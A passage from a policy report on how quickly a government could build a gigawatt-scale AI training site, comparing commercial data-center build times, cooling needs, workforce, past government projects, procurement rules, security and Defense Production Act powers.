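| Site | Clearing began | First operation | Forecast for 1 GW | 1 GW reached | Clearing to 1 GW |
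|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Feb 2025 | Oct 2025 | Feb 2026 | By June 2026 | 1.3 years |
| New Carlisle | Feb 2024 | June 2025 | Jan 2026 | March 2026 | 2.1 years |
| Abilene | May 2024 | Sept 2025 | July 2026 | Nov 2026 | 2.4 years |
| Fayetteville | April 2023 | Oct 2025 | March 2026 | Not reached | More than 3.6 years |
| Prometheus | April 2022 | Oct 2025 | May 2026 | Expected in 2027 | About 5 years |

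All five sites missed their dates. Colossus 2 and New Carlisle passed 1 GW within the January-to-July window but later than forecast, and Abilene was about four months late. The New Carlisle date also depends on the ratio used. Epoch AI's ratio of 1.2 puts the site at almost 1.1 GW in March. At 1.08, the design ratio that AWS's *Indiana Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) lists for the company's data centers in Georgia, New Carlisle would not have passed 1 GW until October.

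Epoch AI called Fayetteville borderline from the start, and its *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* now puts the finished site at 636 MW of IT power, or at most about 890 MW of facility power. Two more buildings are under construction on the campus, but their tenant isn't known.

Part of the miss at Prometheus is due to a change in what Epoch AI counts. In April 2026 it removed six buildings from the site after an industry expert told it that they didn't hold the AI chips it had assumed, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. The rest is a real delay, caused by waiting for electricity. Meta put many of its racks in weatherproof tents, which are quick to build. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* shows that five of the northern tents had roofs by January 2026 but had to wait for a gas plant that wasn't due to be fully running until late November. Epoch AI doesn't expect the last six tents to operate until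 July 2028, when another power plant should be ready.

At Abilene, the problem was finishing the buildings. Epoch AI had assumed that four buildings were running by 1 April 2026, but later that month Oracle wrote that only 200 MW was operational. Epoch AI then pushed back its estimate for the third and fourth buildings to late May, and for the last two from July to November.

Epoch AI made its forecasts only two to eight months ahead, when much of the construction was already visible in satellite images, yet the three sites that reached 1 GW still slipped by two to four months. Officials who draw up a schedule before the land is cleared should therefore allow a margin of at least half a year.

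Money and experience don't guarantee a fast build either. Google started clearing its Omaha site in November 2021, and the first building, with 79 MW, was operating 28 months later. Google may have been in less of a hurry before the AI boom, but a ministry's first project could easily be closer to Omaha's pace than to Memphis's.

### Removing a gigawatt of heat

A hall with 1 GW of IT power gives off 1 GW of heat, plus a little more from power supplies and lighting. The amount of water needed to carry it away follows from a short calculation. Heating a kilogram of water by 1°C takes about 4,186 joules, so if the water warms by 10°C on its way through the halls:

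flow = 1,000,000,000 W ÷ (4,186 J/kg·°C × 10°C) ≈ 24,000 kg per second

That is about 24 tonnes of water a second. The site cools this water and reuses it, so it doesn't consume it. A smaller temperature rise needs a larger flow. The standard sizing rule for cooling towers, which Epoch AI used to check a Google site against its permit, implies a rise of about 5.6°C and therefore 43 tonnes a second.

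Air carries much less heat than liquid. Removing 1 GW with the same 10°C rise would take about 100 tonnes of air a second, or more than 80,000 cubic metres. Racks that draw over 100 kW therefore use liquid cooling.

Besides air-cooled chillers and cooling towers, operators can release the heat outdoors through dry coolers, which blow outside air over pipes full of warm water. A dry cooler uses little electricity and loses no water, but it can't cool the water below the air temperature. Chillers still work on hot days, but their compressors need much more power. SpaceXAI started Colossus 2 with chillers and then added large arrays of dry coolers.

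Evaporative cooling needs less equipment than air cooling but uses more water. At Google's Omaha campus, seven cooling towers can remove about 210 MW of heat, whereas Colossus 2 had 121 air-cooled chillers for 200 MW. At those ratios, a gigawatt site would need about 35 towers or more than 600 chillers. Each kilogram of water that evaporates removes about 2.4 million joules, so if all the heat left this way, the site would lose about 417 kg of water a second, or 36,000 cubic metres a day. That is roughly the household use of 120,000 Americans. The site would draw more water than it evaporates, because evaporation leaves minerals behind and operators have to drain and replace some of the remaining water.

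Amazon avoids chillers and most water use at New Carlisle. Air handlers the size of cargo containers blow outside air through the buildings, and municipal water cools that air in hot weather. AWS says the site will use no cooling water from October to March and will need it for only a few hours on an average day in the other months. All of AWS's data centers in Indiana together withdrew about 92,000 cubic metres of water in 2025. Evaporative cooling would have taken about 20 times as much to run just the seven New Carlisle buildings at 70% load for the second half of that year.

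This works because Trainium2 chips are small and Amazon spreads them out. Each of the first seven buildings has about 57 MW of IT power, compared with 103 MW per building at Abilene. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space. A state that buys Nvidia's racks can't use this design, because those racks need liquid cooling. In Indiana's climate, the state could cool that liquid with dry coolers for most of the year, but in the Gulf it would need chillers or a lot of water.

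Construction can take more water than cooling does. Amazon asked for permission to pump 2.2 million gallons an hour out of the wet ground at New Carlisle for up to 730 days. That is about 200,000 cubic metres a day, more than five times what a gigawatt site cooled entirely by evaporation would lose. Some neighbours reported dry wells, and state officials were investigating the pumping in mid-2025.

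### The argument over Colossus 2

Outsiders can also use the cooling equipment to check how much computing a site could be running. In January 2026, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW. Epoch AI's satellite images suggested it had only about 350 MW of cooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

Epoch AI estimates cooling capacity from the number and size of the fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. The true capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, depending on how fast the fans run. Even at twice the estimate, Colossus 2 would have 700 MW of cooling. Where Epoch AI could check its model against another figure, its estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. An error of that size would put Colossus 2's real cooling capacity between about 300 and 450 MW.

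Analysts can make a bigger mistake if they misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. But SpaceX's own filing later supported the low figure for Colossus 2. It describes a first cluster with about 210 MW of computing power and a second with 220 MW, and Epoch AI's images suggest that the second wasn't ready until about April. Musk's claim of a gigawatt became plausible in June, five months after he announced it.

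### Ordering the equipment

Builders need to order the electrical equipment first. Switchgear usually arrives within the time needed to build a hall, but large transformers take about a year longer.

Chillers can arrive sooner, at least for a determined buyer. SpaceXAI had 121 of them on site at Colossus 2 about 27 weeks after clearing began, though it may have ordered some before clearing started. A gigawatt site cooled entirely by chillers would need five times as many. It seems fair to allow a government six months to a year for the first batch, with later batches arriving as the halls go up.

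Owners can also leave equipment out. Meta's tents at Prometheus use factory-built power and cooling modules and have no backup diesel generators, according to Data Centre Magazine (2026). A training site can tolerate a power failure better than a hospital or a bank because the job can resume from its last saved state. The owner loses computing time but doesn't cut off any customers. The cooling still needs enough stored energy to protect the chips while they shut down.

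On the state-production route, cooling equipment would be among the easier parts to make. A dry cooler is mostly fans, metal tubes and a steel frame, which factories in many countries could produce. Large chillers need good compressors, which fewer companies make, but a country with a refrigeration industry could probably supply its own within a year or two.

### Four thousand workers

About 4,000 people worked at New Carlisle in a typical week in mid-2025, according to Weise and Metz. The Indiana Citizen similarly reports that, at the height of construction, the number of workers passing through each day was more than double the town's population of under 2,000. Local hotels filled up, and Amazon agreed to pay $7 million for road improvements. Epoch AI reports about 3,000 workers at Abilene in July 2025.

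If these numbers had held for the whole construction period, both sites would have needed about 9 worker-years per megawatt, or 9,000 for a gigawatt. The true figure is probably lower, because fewer people work on a site at the beginning and the end. At $150,000 per worker-year, 9,000 worker-years would cost $1.35 billion, about a ninth of the $12 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI assigns to construction. A government could pay 50% more to attract workers and add less than 2% to the total cost of the site.

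Higher pay can draw skilled workers from other projects but can't quickly increase their number. The scarcest are electricians, who in the United States usually spend four or five years as apprentices. A data center needs far more of them than an ordinary building of its size because much of the work is cabling, switchgear and testing. If a third of the workers at New Carlisle were electricians, the site would have employed about 1,300, a tiny share of the roughly 800,000 in the country. But few electricians live near any one site, and many data centers need them at the same time. In Texas alone, Epoch AI tracks 15 large AI sites.

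Amazon has responded by paying for training. In Indiana it offers a two-day course in splicing optical fibre and a paid programme that prepares people for apprenticeships. Fibre splicers can therefore be trained during construction, but someone who starts an electrical apprenticeship when site clearing begins won't qualify until after the site is finished. Apprentices can do useful work before then, but only under supervision. A country with few electricians would have to bring them in from abroad, as the Gulf states do for much of their construction.

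Military engineers could replace some of these people. Army and navy construction units know how to clear land, pour concrete and build roads, often in difficult places, and they could start without a tender. But they have few electricians with experience of large substations or data halls. The US Army battalion that specialises in supplying electricity has only a few hundred soldiers. Using several thousand military engineers at one site for two years would also take them away from their other duties.

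The US Army Corps of Engineers could be more useful as the client. Its mostly civilian staff plan large projects and supervise the private companies that carry them out. The Corps could hire and coordinate several contractors, as Amazon did at New Carlisle, but it would still have to compete with other projects for electricians.

A state construction company can replace private builders more completely, if the country has a good one. China's state-owned builders are among the largest in the world and have their own engineers, equipment and long-standing subcontractors. The first AI building at Horinger took 20 months from clearing to operation, compared with 16 at New Carlisle and Abilene, so China's record with AI sites doesn't show that state builders would be faster. Huawei may have had little reason to hurry, though, if its chips weren't ready. In most other countries, a new state company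 would have to hire its managers and electricians from the private builders it was meant to replace.

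## What governments have built, and how long it took

In the 1950s, the US government built uranium enrichment plants that used more than a gigawatt each. No government is publicly known to have built a computing site of that size. The largest public supercomputers use 20 to 40 MW. The US government now leaves bigger projects to companies, even on its own land.

### Three exascale supercomputers

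Supercomputers are the closest thing to a training cluster that governments regularly buy. The US Department of Energy has three exascale machines, each able to do more than 10¹⁸ high-precision calculations per second. Frontier is at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Aurora is at Argonne near Chicago, and El Capitan is at Livermore in California, where scientists use it mainly for nuclear weapons work. The power figures come from the standard speed test for supercomputers.

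| Machine | Request for proposals | Contract | Installation | After acceptance tests | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | April 2018 | May 2019 | Finished Oct 2021 | Open to all users April 2023 | 21 MW |
| Aurora | Jan 2014 | April 2015, replaced in 2019 | Finished June 2023 | Open to all users Jan 2025 | 39 MW |
| El Capitan | April 2018 | Aug 2019 | Began July 2023 | Dedicated Jan 2025 | 30 MW |

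Frontier and El Capitan came out of the same competition. The US Department of Energy took 13 months to agree the contract for Frontier and 16 months for El Capitan, each worth about $600 million. Crews finished installing Frontier 29 months after its contract, and engineers then spent 18 months testing it and fixing faults before it was open to all its users. In October 2022, programme director Justin Whitt said that a full day without a hardware failure would be outstanding. Frontier has fewer than 38,000 accelerators, about a twelfth as many as a gigawatt site would have if it used Blackwell chips.

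The Department of Energy's Aurora supercomputer took 11 years. In 2015 the department ordered a $200 million machine from Intel for delivery in 2018, but Intel cancelled the processor it was supposed to use. The department then changed the order to a much larger machine, due in 2021. Intel had trouble making the accelerators for it, and the last of them arrived two years late.

These schedules are a poor guide to how long it takes to buy an accelerator that already exists. The department ordered all three machines years before their chips were ready, and the contracts paid for part of the development. AMD launched El Capitan's processor in December 2023, more than four years after the contract. For a state buying finished products, the year or more of contracting and the long testing period are more useful figures.

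European projects that bought chips already in production went faster. JUPITER, a German machine with about 24,000 Nvidia processors, was contracted in October 2023 and running by September 2025. The British government announced Isambard-AI, with about 5,400 of the same processors, in September 2023 and opened it in July 2025. Both took about two years, only slightly longer than Amazon and Crusoe took to go from clearing land to running their first buildings. But JUPITER used only about 16 MW in its speed test, while each of those first buildings had 57 to 103 MW of IT power.

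The difference in scale is the main reason for caution. El Capitan has about 44,000 processors, each with roughly the peak 8-bit speed of an H100, so it has less than 4% of the computing power of a gigawatt-class site. Livermore spent about two years and $100 million raising its computing centre's power supply from 45 MW to 85 MW. Such an upgrade gives a laboratory useful experience with contractors and utilities, but not experience in securing a gigawatt of power.

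### Larger machines with company money

In October 2025, the department announced systems much closer in size to those that AI companies use. Nvidia and Oracle are to build Solstice at Argonne with 100,000 Blackwell processors, after a 10,000-processor machine called Equinox. At the ratios in Epoch AI's data, Solstice would have about 250,000 H100e and need 220 MW of IT power, making it about a fifth the size of a gigawatt-class site.

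The department is getting these machines through partnerships with companies rather than its usual purchases. Argonne described Solstice as a public-private partnership that includes industry investment. An official told Reuters that the department would host two AMD systems, Lux and Discovery, at Oak Ridge, while the companies would provide them and pay the capital costs, and both sides would share the computing time. In exchange for sharing the machines, the government gets access without first asking Congress for the full price.

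This approach can be very fast when the chips already exist. AMD planned to have Lux running within about six months of the announcement. Discovery, which needs a future AMD chip, has a more traditional schedule. The department asked for proposals in July 2024, chose the supplier 15 months later, and expects delivery in 2028 and the first users in 2029. A government that needs to train a model soon should therefore buy the best chip available, even if a better one is due later.

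The department's Genesis Mission spreads its money too widely to pay for a frontier training site. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports that officials announced the first 278 projects in July 2026, eight months after President Trump signed the order creating the programme. Its consortium has more than 340 members, including 157 companies, 142 universities and the department's national laboratories. Microsoft contributed $60 million, including $40 million in cloud computing and AI credits for researchers over three years. This gives many scientists access to computers that companies already own, but doesn't give the government one large cluster.

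### The NSA's data center in Utah

The best-known large data center that the US government has built for itself is the NSA's at Camp Williams, a National Guard base near Salt Lake City. It has a 65 MW power supply, about a twentieth of what a gigawatt-class site needs. The agency announced the project in October 2009. The Army Corps of Engineers managed construction, and a group of private builders broke ground in January 2011.

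Electrical failures then delayed the opening. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2013 that there had been ten arc failures at the site in 13 months. In an arc failure, current jumps through the air between conductors and releases enough heat to melt metal. Each failure did up to $100,000 of damage, and together they delayed the project by about a year. Investigators from the Corps found that the builders had bypassed normal quality checks to save time. The builders and the Corps disagreed about the causes.

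The NSA finished the Utah center around May 2014, 40 months after breaking ground and four and a half years after announcing it. Amazon built most of a gigawatt at New Carlisle in less time. Construction in Utah cost about $1.5 billion without the computers, or $23 million per megawatt. That is roughly twice the $12 million per megawatt that Epoch AI now assumes for company sites, even before adjusting for inflation. Part of the extra cost was for security, and the site was also built to store data, so its cost per megawatt is a poor guide to a training site's. The failures are more relevant, because a government that skips checks to meet a deadline may lose the time it saved when it switches on the power.

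### Gigawatts for uranium

During the Korean War, the US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear weapons programme, built two new enrichment plants at Paducah in Kentucky and Portsmouth in Ohio. They separated the two main kinds of uranium by pumping a uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, which took a lot of electricity. By the late 1950s, each plant could use roughly 2 GW around the clock, more than a gigawatt-class AI site needs today, including cooling.

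The commission owned the plants, but private contractors built and ran them. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, built one of the new power stations, and groups of private utilities built the others. The table gives months from the start of construction at each site, and the power station figures are approximate.

| Site | Builder or owner | Power | First operation | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
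| Paducah enrichment plant | F.H. McGraw, for the commission | Used about 2 GW | 20 months | 4 years |
| Shawnee coal plant | Tennessee Valley Authority | Supplied 1.75 GW | 27 months | Almost 6 years |
| Joppa coal plant | Five private utilities | Supplied 1.1 GW | 30 months | 4.5 years |
| Portsmouth enrichment plant | Peter Kiewit, for the commission | Used about 2 GW | 22 months | 40 months |
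| Kyger Creek and Clifty Creek coal plants | A group of private utilities | Supplied 2.4 GW | 26 months | 40 months |

Portsmouth is the stronger precedent. Congress approved money for the expansion in July 1952, the commission chose the site in August, and construction began in November. The builders finished in March 1956, and the two power stations were ready at almost the same time. The whole project, including more than 2 GW of new generation, took less than four years from the appropriation.

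Both enrichment plants started operating before their own power stations did, using electricity from the existing grid. At Portsmouth, the utilities could borrow the money for two large coal plants because the commission had signed a 25-year agreement to buy the power. A government could sign a similar agreement for a training site today without owning a power company.

Several advantages the commission had in the 1950s no longer exist. It already had a working design from its wartime plant at Oak Ridge, American factories could supply the boilers and turbines, and a priority rating could move its orders ahead of others. More than 20,000 people worked at Portsmouth at the peak, five times as many as at New Carlisle. No national law required an environmental review before construction.

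Building so quickly also left uranium in the ground at Paducah. ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) reports that the department expects to finish the cleanup in 2065, for about $17 billion. A data center wouldn't leave uranium behind, so a modern project could be fast without creating that problem.

The US government organised gigawatt-scale construction within four years when it built the enrichment plants, but it relied on private builders, operators and equipment makers throughout, so the plants aren't evidence that it could have done this without industry. In this report's terms, it took the contracting route, with unusually strong political support.

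### The same land, with the government as landlord

The Department of Energy now wants AI data centers on this land. In April 2025, it listed 16 possible sites and asked companies for ideas (*DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country*, 2025). In the accompanying request for information, it set a target of starting construction by the end of 2025 and operating by the end of 2027 (Department of Energy, 2025).

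In July 2025, the Department of Energy chose four of the 16 sites for the first projects. According to its *NNSA Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*, it called for applications for the Idaho site on 9 September and for proposals for Oak Ridge and Savannah River on 30 September. The first formal call came nearly half a year after the list of sites.

Savannah River, in South Carolina, used to make plutonium and tritium for nuclear weapons. It belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for those weapons. Proposals were due on 5 December 2025, and on 20 July 2026 NNSA chose Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a lease (NNSA, 2026). That was almost ten months after the call for proposals and 15 months after the department listed the site.

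Amentum plans a 1 GW data center at Savannah River with about 2 GW of on-site generation, first from gas and later from nuclear power. The government has chosen Amentum to negotiate a lease, but MeriTalk reports that this isn't a final award. The two sides still have to agree on terms, and the project needs permits, safety and security reviews, and other federal approvals. The 2025 target for starting construction had already passed when the government chose Amentum.

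The lease would also leave almost all the work to the company. In its call for proposals, NNSA made the company responsible for designing, financing, permitting, building, owning and operating the data center and its power supply, and for removing them when the lease ends. The government would contribute the land and some oversight.

Paducah has moved slightly faster. The Department of Energy asked for offers in November 2025 and eight months later chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop and operate a 1.8 GW campus. According to the department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), the power company NextEra will build and own 2 GW of gas plants and up to 2.6 GW of batteries. State regulators still have to approve the power supply agreement.

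The department expects construction to finish in 2031. The Investing News Network (2026) gives 2032, with the first parts running in 2028. Either completion date would be about six years after the call for offers. The first parts would take two to three years, which matters more to someone who wants to start training early.

Brookfield had no tenant for the site when it announced the plan and was still talking to possible users, according to the Associated Press' *Energy Department to Turn Kentucky Uranium Plant into Data Center* (2026). The article also says Brookfield expects to spend 30% of the $100 billion total on the buildings and power supply and the rest on computing equipment. That is about $17 billion per gigawatt for buildings and power and $39 billion for computing equipment, compared with Epoch AI's figures of $12 billion and $26 billion. The power plants and batteries explain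 part of the gap, and Brookfield may also expect to pay more for newer chips. A government budget based on today's average of $38 billion per gigawatt could be too small.

### Portsmouth's ten gigawatts

Portsmouth now has the largest project, although it wasn't one of the four sites chosen in July 2025. In March 2026, the Department of Energy announced a plan by SB Energy, a subsidiary of SoftBank, to build a 10 GW data center there (*Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy*, 2026). The plan includes 9.2 GW of new gas generation, backed by $33.3 billion that Japan promised as part of a trade deal. The Department of Energy (2026) is leasing the land to a company affiliated with SB Energy, which has agreed to pay for new transmission lines and faster cleanup.

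OpenAI joined the project in August. According to OpenAI (2026), SB Energy will build, own and operate the data center, and OpenAI will rent about 8 GW of IT power for 20 years. If cooling and losses add a quarter to that, the total matches the 10 GW in the department's plan. The first 800 MW should be available in 2028, largely using electrical infrastructure that the utility AEP already has, and the rest by 2032.

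If the 2028 date holds, OpenAI will have avoided years of waiting for a large grid connection by using the old site. A government could gain the same advantage by keeping such a site for its own cluster. The remaining gigawatts need new power plants and transmission lines, which are subject to the same waits for turbines and grid equipment as other projects.

The government may have a larger role in the power supply than in the data center. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Smith (2026), *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease*, the US government owns the electricity for the campus, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was helping to choose which company got it. The government would pay SB Energy a fee to run the power plant. The US and Japanese governments would share the proceeds from power sales, and the US share would rise to 90% once Japan had recovered its investment.

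The report dates from July, before OpenAI signed, and the final terms may differ. In October, assistant energy secretary Tim Walsh said that no public dollars were involved, according to WCPO's *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*. Both accounts can be true if the fee comes out of power sales. They suggest that a government could own the electricity for a very large site without paying for construction, then decide who uses it, in this case OpenAI.

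Portsmouth isn't as far along as its announcements imply. The Department of Energy held a ground-breaking event on 20 March 2026. Eight months later, in a draft summary of terms for a deal with SB Energy, Pike County (2026) still expected construction to begin in 2026. The county approved the draft on 18 November, but it isn't binding. *Pike County Residents Pack Waverly Meeting Over Data Center Term Sheet* (Tackett, 2026) reports that the county's lawyer told residents a week later that nothing had been decided.

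The power supply also needs approval. Ohio's Power Siting Board has scheduled a public hearing for 10 December on a 1.77 GW gas plant beside the site, according to O'Connell's *Pike County Power Plant for Data Center Gets Dec. 10 Hearing*. A second plant of up to 5 GW is at an earlier stage, and AEP hasn't chosen a route for a new high-voltage line. Local opposition could slow these decisions. WCPO cites a recent poll in which 75% of likely Ohio voters opposed building data centers in their community.

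| Site | Planned size | Who builds and owns the data center | First operation | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savannah River | 1 GW | Amentum, if it gets the lease | No date | Lease talks and federal reviews |
| Paducah | 1.8 GW | Brookfield | 2028 | Tenant and power agreement outstanding when announced in July |
| Portsmouth | About 8 GW of IT power | SB Energy, for OpenAI | 2028 | County agreement and power plant approvals outstanding |

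If these dates are right, none of the three projects will meet the original target of operating by the end of 2027. The department's announcements mention possible benefits for research and national security, but none of the agreements would give the government its own training cluster. The agreements do show that a government can offer large areas of industrial land it already owns, with water and transmission lines in place, which a private developer can't easily buy.

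### Classified work in company clouds

Intelligence and defence agencies already use commercial computers for classified work. *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* (Edwards, 2026) describes a plan by Amazon's cloud company and Nvidia to install 100,000 accelerators for the US government. The accelerators would handle work at or above Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's category for cloud systems with secret information. They would need about 220 MW of IT power if each drew as much as a Blackwell chip, and more if they were the newer Rubin chips.

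These accelerators are 5% of the two million Nvidia chips that Amazon plans to add in 2027 and 2028, so the government can benefit from Amazon's place in the queue. The classified machines may be spread across several sites, though, and serve many agencies at once. In November 2025, Amazon announced plans to spend up to $50 billion on about 1.3 GW of capacity for government customers across several secure regions. That would be enough power for a gigawatt-class site, but a single training run might not be able to use all of it.

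CoreWeave, which rents accelerators to AI laboratories, is moving into the same market. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, reports that CoreWeave will put its systems inside sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the secure rooms where agencies store and discuss classified intelligence. The defence contractor Leidos will obtain the security approvals and design the secure systems, because CoreWeave can't do either alone. Constantin argues that the constraint here is clearance, not chip supply. That seems plausible for a few thousand accelerators, but a government that wanted hundreds of thousands would face both constraints.

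This is probably the fastest way to get a classified training cluster if a state is willing to keep a cloud company as a partner. Otherwise, the state would have to develop the cloud company's skills and the security contractor's itself, at the same time.

### Money, competition and protests

A ministry needs legal authority to spend before it can sign a contract. American agencies start planning their budgets about a year and a half before the financial year begins, so a new project that follows the normal cycle may wait nearly two years for money. A $38 billion site would cost about three-quarters of the Department of Energy's annual budget. Congress can move much faster in an emergency, as it did for the enrichment plants in 1952 and for the March 2020 economic relief package, which it passed within weeks.

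Finding a supplier takes roughly another year. The department took 13 to 16 months to go from a request for proposals to a choice or a contract for its supercomputers, and eight to ten months to choose developers for Paducah and Savannah River. In February, NNSA (2026) asked for bids to run the whole Savannah River site. It received them in May and was still evaluating them in August. It extended the existing operator's contract to September 2027 so that work could continue.

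A losing bidder can then delay the start. In the United States, it can protest to the Government Accountability Office, which has 100 days to decide, and work on the contract usually has to stop in the meantime. A lawsuit can take much longer. The Pentagon asked for bids on a large cloud contract called JEDI in July 2018 and chose Microsoft in October 2019. Amazon sued, and in February 2020 a judge ordered work to stop. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021 and divided the work among four companies in December 2022, almost four and a half years after it first asked for bids.

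JEDI is an extreme case, and the Pentagon could have reduced the risk by dividing the work from the start. American law also lets agencies limit competition for urgent or secret projects, and continue during a bid protest if they can show a pressing need. A government buying Nvidia systems could also justify limiting competition on the grounds that few other suppliers could fill the order. It would still need competent contract staff to document this well enough to survive a challenge.

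### Environmental review

A federal project also needs an environmental review under the National Environmental Policy Act, a 1970 law. A private project may avoid this if it needs no federal land, money or permit. The most thorough kind of review, an environmental impact statement, took a median of three and a half years between 2010 and 2018. In 2023, Congress limited these statements to two years and shorter reviews to one, though agencies can extend both limits.

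The department can save time at sites it has already studied, and some projects qualify for an exemption. The review can run alongside design, budgeting and the search for suppliers, so it delays the project only if everything else is ready first, or if a court finds the review inadequate and stops the work. The White House has been trying to shorten reviews for data centers since July 2025, but a faster review may be easier to challenge in court.

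Other countries have their own versions of these steps. A government with firm control of its parliament, courts and land could complete most of them in weeks, while a European ministry has to follow EU rules on public tenders and environmental assessment. A democratic government that follows its normal procedures should probably allow one to two years between deciding to build and starting to clear land. Companies also need time before clearing, as Amazon's search for a site in Indiana shows, so such a government would take perhaps six months to a year longer than a company.

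### Cleared people and secure rooms

Security affects who can build the site, who can work there and how it can connect to the outside world. In 2024 and 2025, a top-secret clearance in the United States took around eight months on average. A government can start this process when it hires its engineers, and it can use people from national laboratories who already have clearances. It will have more trouble clearing specialists from AI companies, many of whom are foreign citizens.

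Vetting a construction workforce of 4,000 to the same standard would be much slower. It would be more practical to let ordinary crews build the shell, cooling and electrical systems, and to use cleared workers only for the network and secure rooms. Inspectors would then have to search what the ordinary crews built. Soviet workers started building the US embassy in Moscow in 1979, and American inspectors later found listening devices throughout the structure. The United States stopped work in 1985, eventually had American crews rebuild the top floors, and didn't move in until 2000.

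A SCIF needs solid walls, alarms, controlled entrances and protection against signals leaking out. An official also has to inspect the finished room and accredit it for classified work. Including these features in the design costs less than adding them to a finished hall. If a site had eight buildings, officials could accredit them one by one, so that the first could start operating while builders worked on the others.

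Livermore first ran El Capitan on an unclassified network, where the suppliers' engineers could help find faults, and moved it to classified work later in 2025. A government could save some time by doing the same with a training cluster during burn-in and practice runs, as long as no secret data or valuable model was on it yet.

### Protecting the model itself

A training run produces a set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for the training. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes and would fit on a thumb-sized drive. Thieves could steal the weights through the network, a hidden flaw in the equipment or an employee, so a building that keeps intruders out isn't enough.

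A 2024 RAND study on securing model weights described 38 ways to steal them and five levels of protection. The highest level is meant to withstand most attacks by the world's most capable intelligence services. RAND concluded that no AI company could reach that level at the time, and that doing so would require help from national security agencies. A state with a strong intelligence service therefore has some advantage over a commercial laboratory, though staff at agencies such as the NSA have also taken secrets.

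Protection at that level requires operators to keep the weights on an isolated network, restrict how much data can leave it and give very few people access to a complete copy. They also need to check incoming hardware, including spare parts. If a supplier's engineers can't log in from outside, the supplier has to send cleared people to the site. Technicians may also have to destroy failed drives instead of returning them for repair. At Meta's rate, the cluster would have around 170 hardware faults a day, so even a small delay to each repair would leave more of it idle.

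## Legal powers to jump the queue or take over existing sites

Much of the wait for chips and electricity is time spent behind other customers' orders. Nvidia could fill a gigawatt-class site with about a month's output, and GE Vernova could make the turbines in about six weeks. The US government can move ahead of other customers under the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, early in the Korean War. The act is the basis for the priority ratings that the U.S.-China commission proposed for AI.

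### Priority, allocation and money

Title I of the Act authorises these ratings, which come in two levels. A DO order takes precedence over unrated orders, and a DX order takes precedence over both DO and unrated orders. The Pentagon puts ratings on about 300,000 orders a year and reserves DX for a short list of its most urgent programmes. The Federal Register's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) gives the example of DX-A2, a rating for missile programmes.

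A rated order has to serve national defense, which the Act defines to include energy production and critical infrastructure. A training cluster for the Pentagon or the nuclear weapons laboratories would almost certainly qualify. Officials can also use the Act for energy equipment more easily than a year ago. Covington's *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026) explains that a March 2026 executive order let the Energy Secretary use powers that had belonged to the Commerce Department. The White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026), an order from September, extended those powers to the Interior Secretary.

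Title I also covers allocation, in which the government divides a scarce material or a factory's capacity among its users. For example, the government could tell turbine makers to reserve a tenth of next year's production for rated orders. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), to control a civilian market in this way, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential, and that the government can't otherwise meet defense needs without causing hardship.

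Title III is the part of the Act that can increase supply, through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and promises to buy. On 20 April 2026, the president declared transformers, substations, circuit breakers and the steel for transformer cores essential to national defense, in the White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026). He also waived several legal requirements, including a rule that Congress must approve spending of more than $50 million on one shortage. But the declaration doesn't oblige companies to do anything, as Foley's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy* (2026) points out.

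The Defense Production Act's weak point is funding. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* found that the main existing source of money was whatever remained of $1 billion from 2025. A single large transformer factory can cost several hundred million dollars. The Pentagon has asked for another $30.4 billion, almost all of it through a budget procedure that depends on one party controlling Congress.

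Officials have meanwhile spent money on other goals. In October they announced $150 million for petrol and diesel production, and Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes funding for a gas pipeline to New York. Schadlow's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* (2025) credits the Act with filling gaps in emergencies but finds its record on lasting improvements in industry mixed.

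### A law on short extensions

Most of the Act's powers expire on 11 December 2026. Congress first moved the expiry date from January to September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). It then extended the powers by ten weeks in a stopgap funding law signed in early September.

A House bill would renew the Act until 2031 but allow priority ratings only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. The change might not restrict a president much, since Trump declared a national energy emergency in January 2025 and could declare another for AI.

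Congress has renewed the Act dozens of times, so another extension is likely. The annual defense bill, which usually carries the extension, has uncertain prospects before Democrats take control of both chambers in January, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). A government planning to rely on rated orders for two or three years would want a longer renewal first.

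### A rated order for six turbines

Suppose the Department of Energy wants to order six 380 MW gas turbines, enough to run the site with two in reserve, from GE Vernova, which builds its large turbines in South Carolina. The department first has to place the project under an approved programme and choose a rating. It then writes an order with the rating, a specific delivery date, an official's signature and a statement that the supplier must follow the priority rules.

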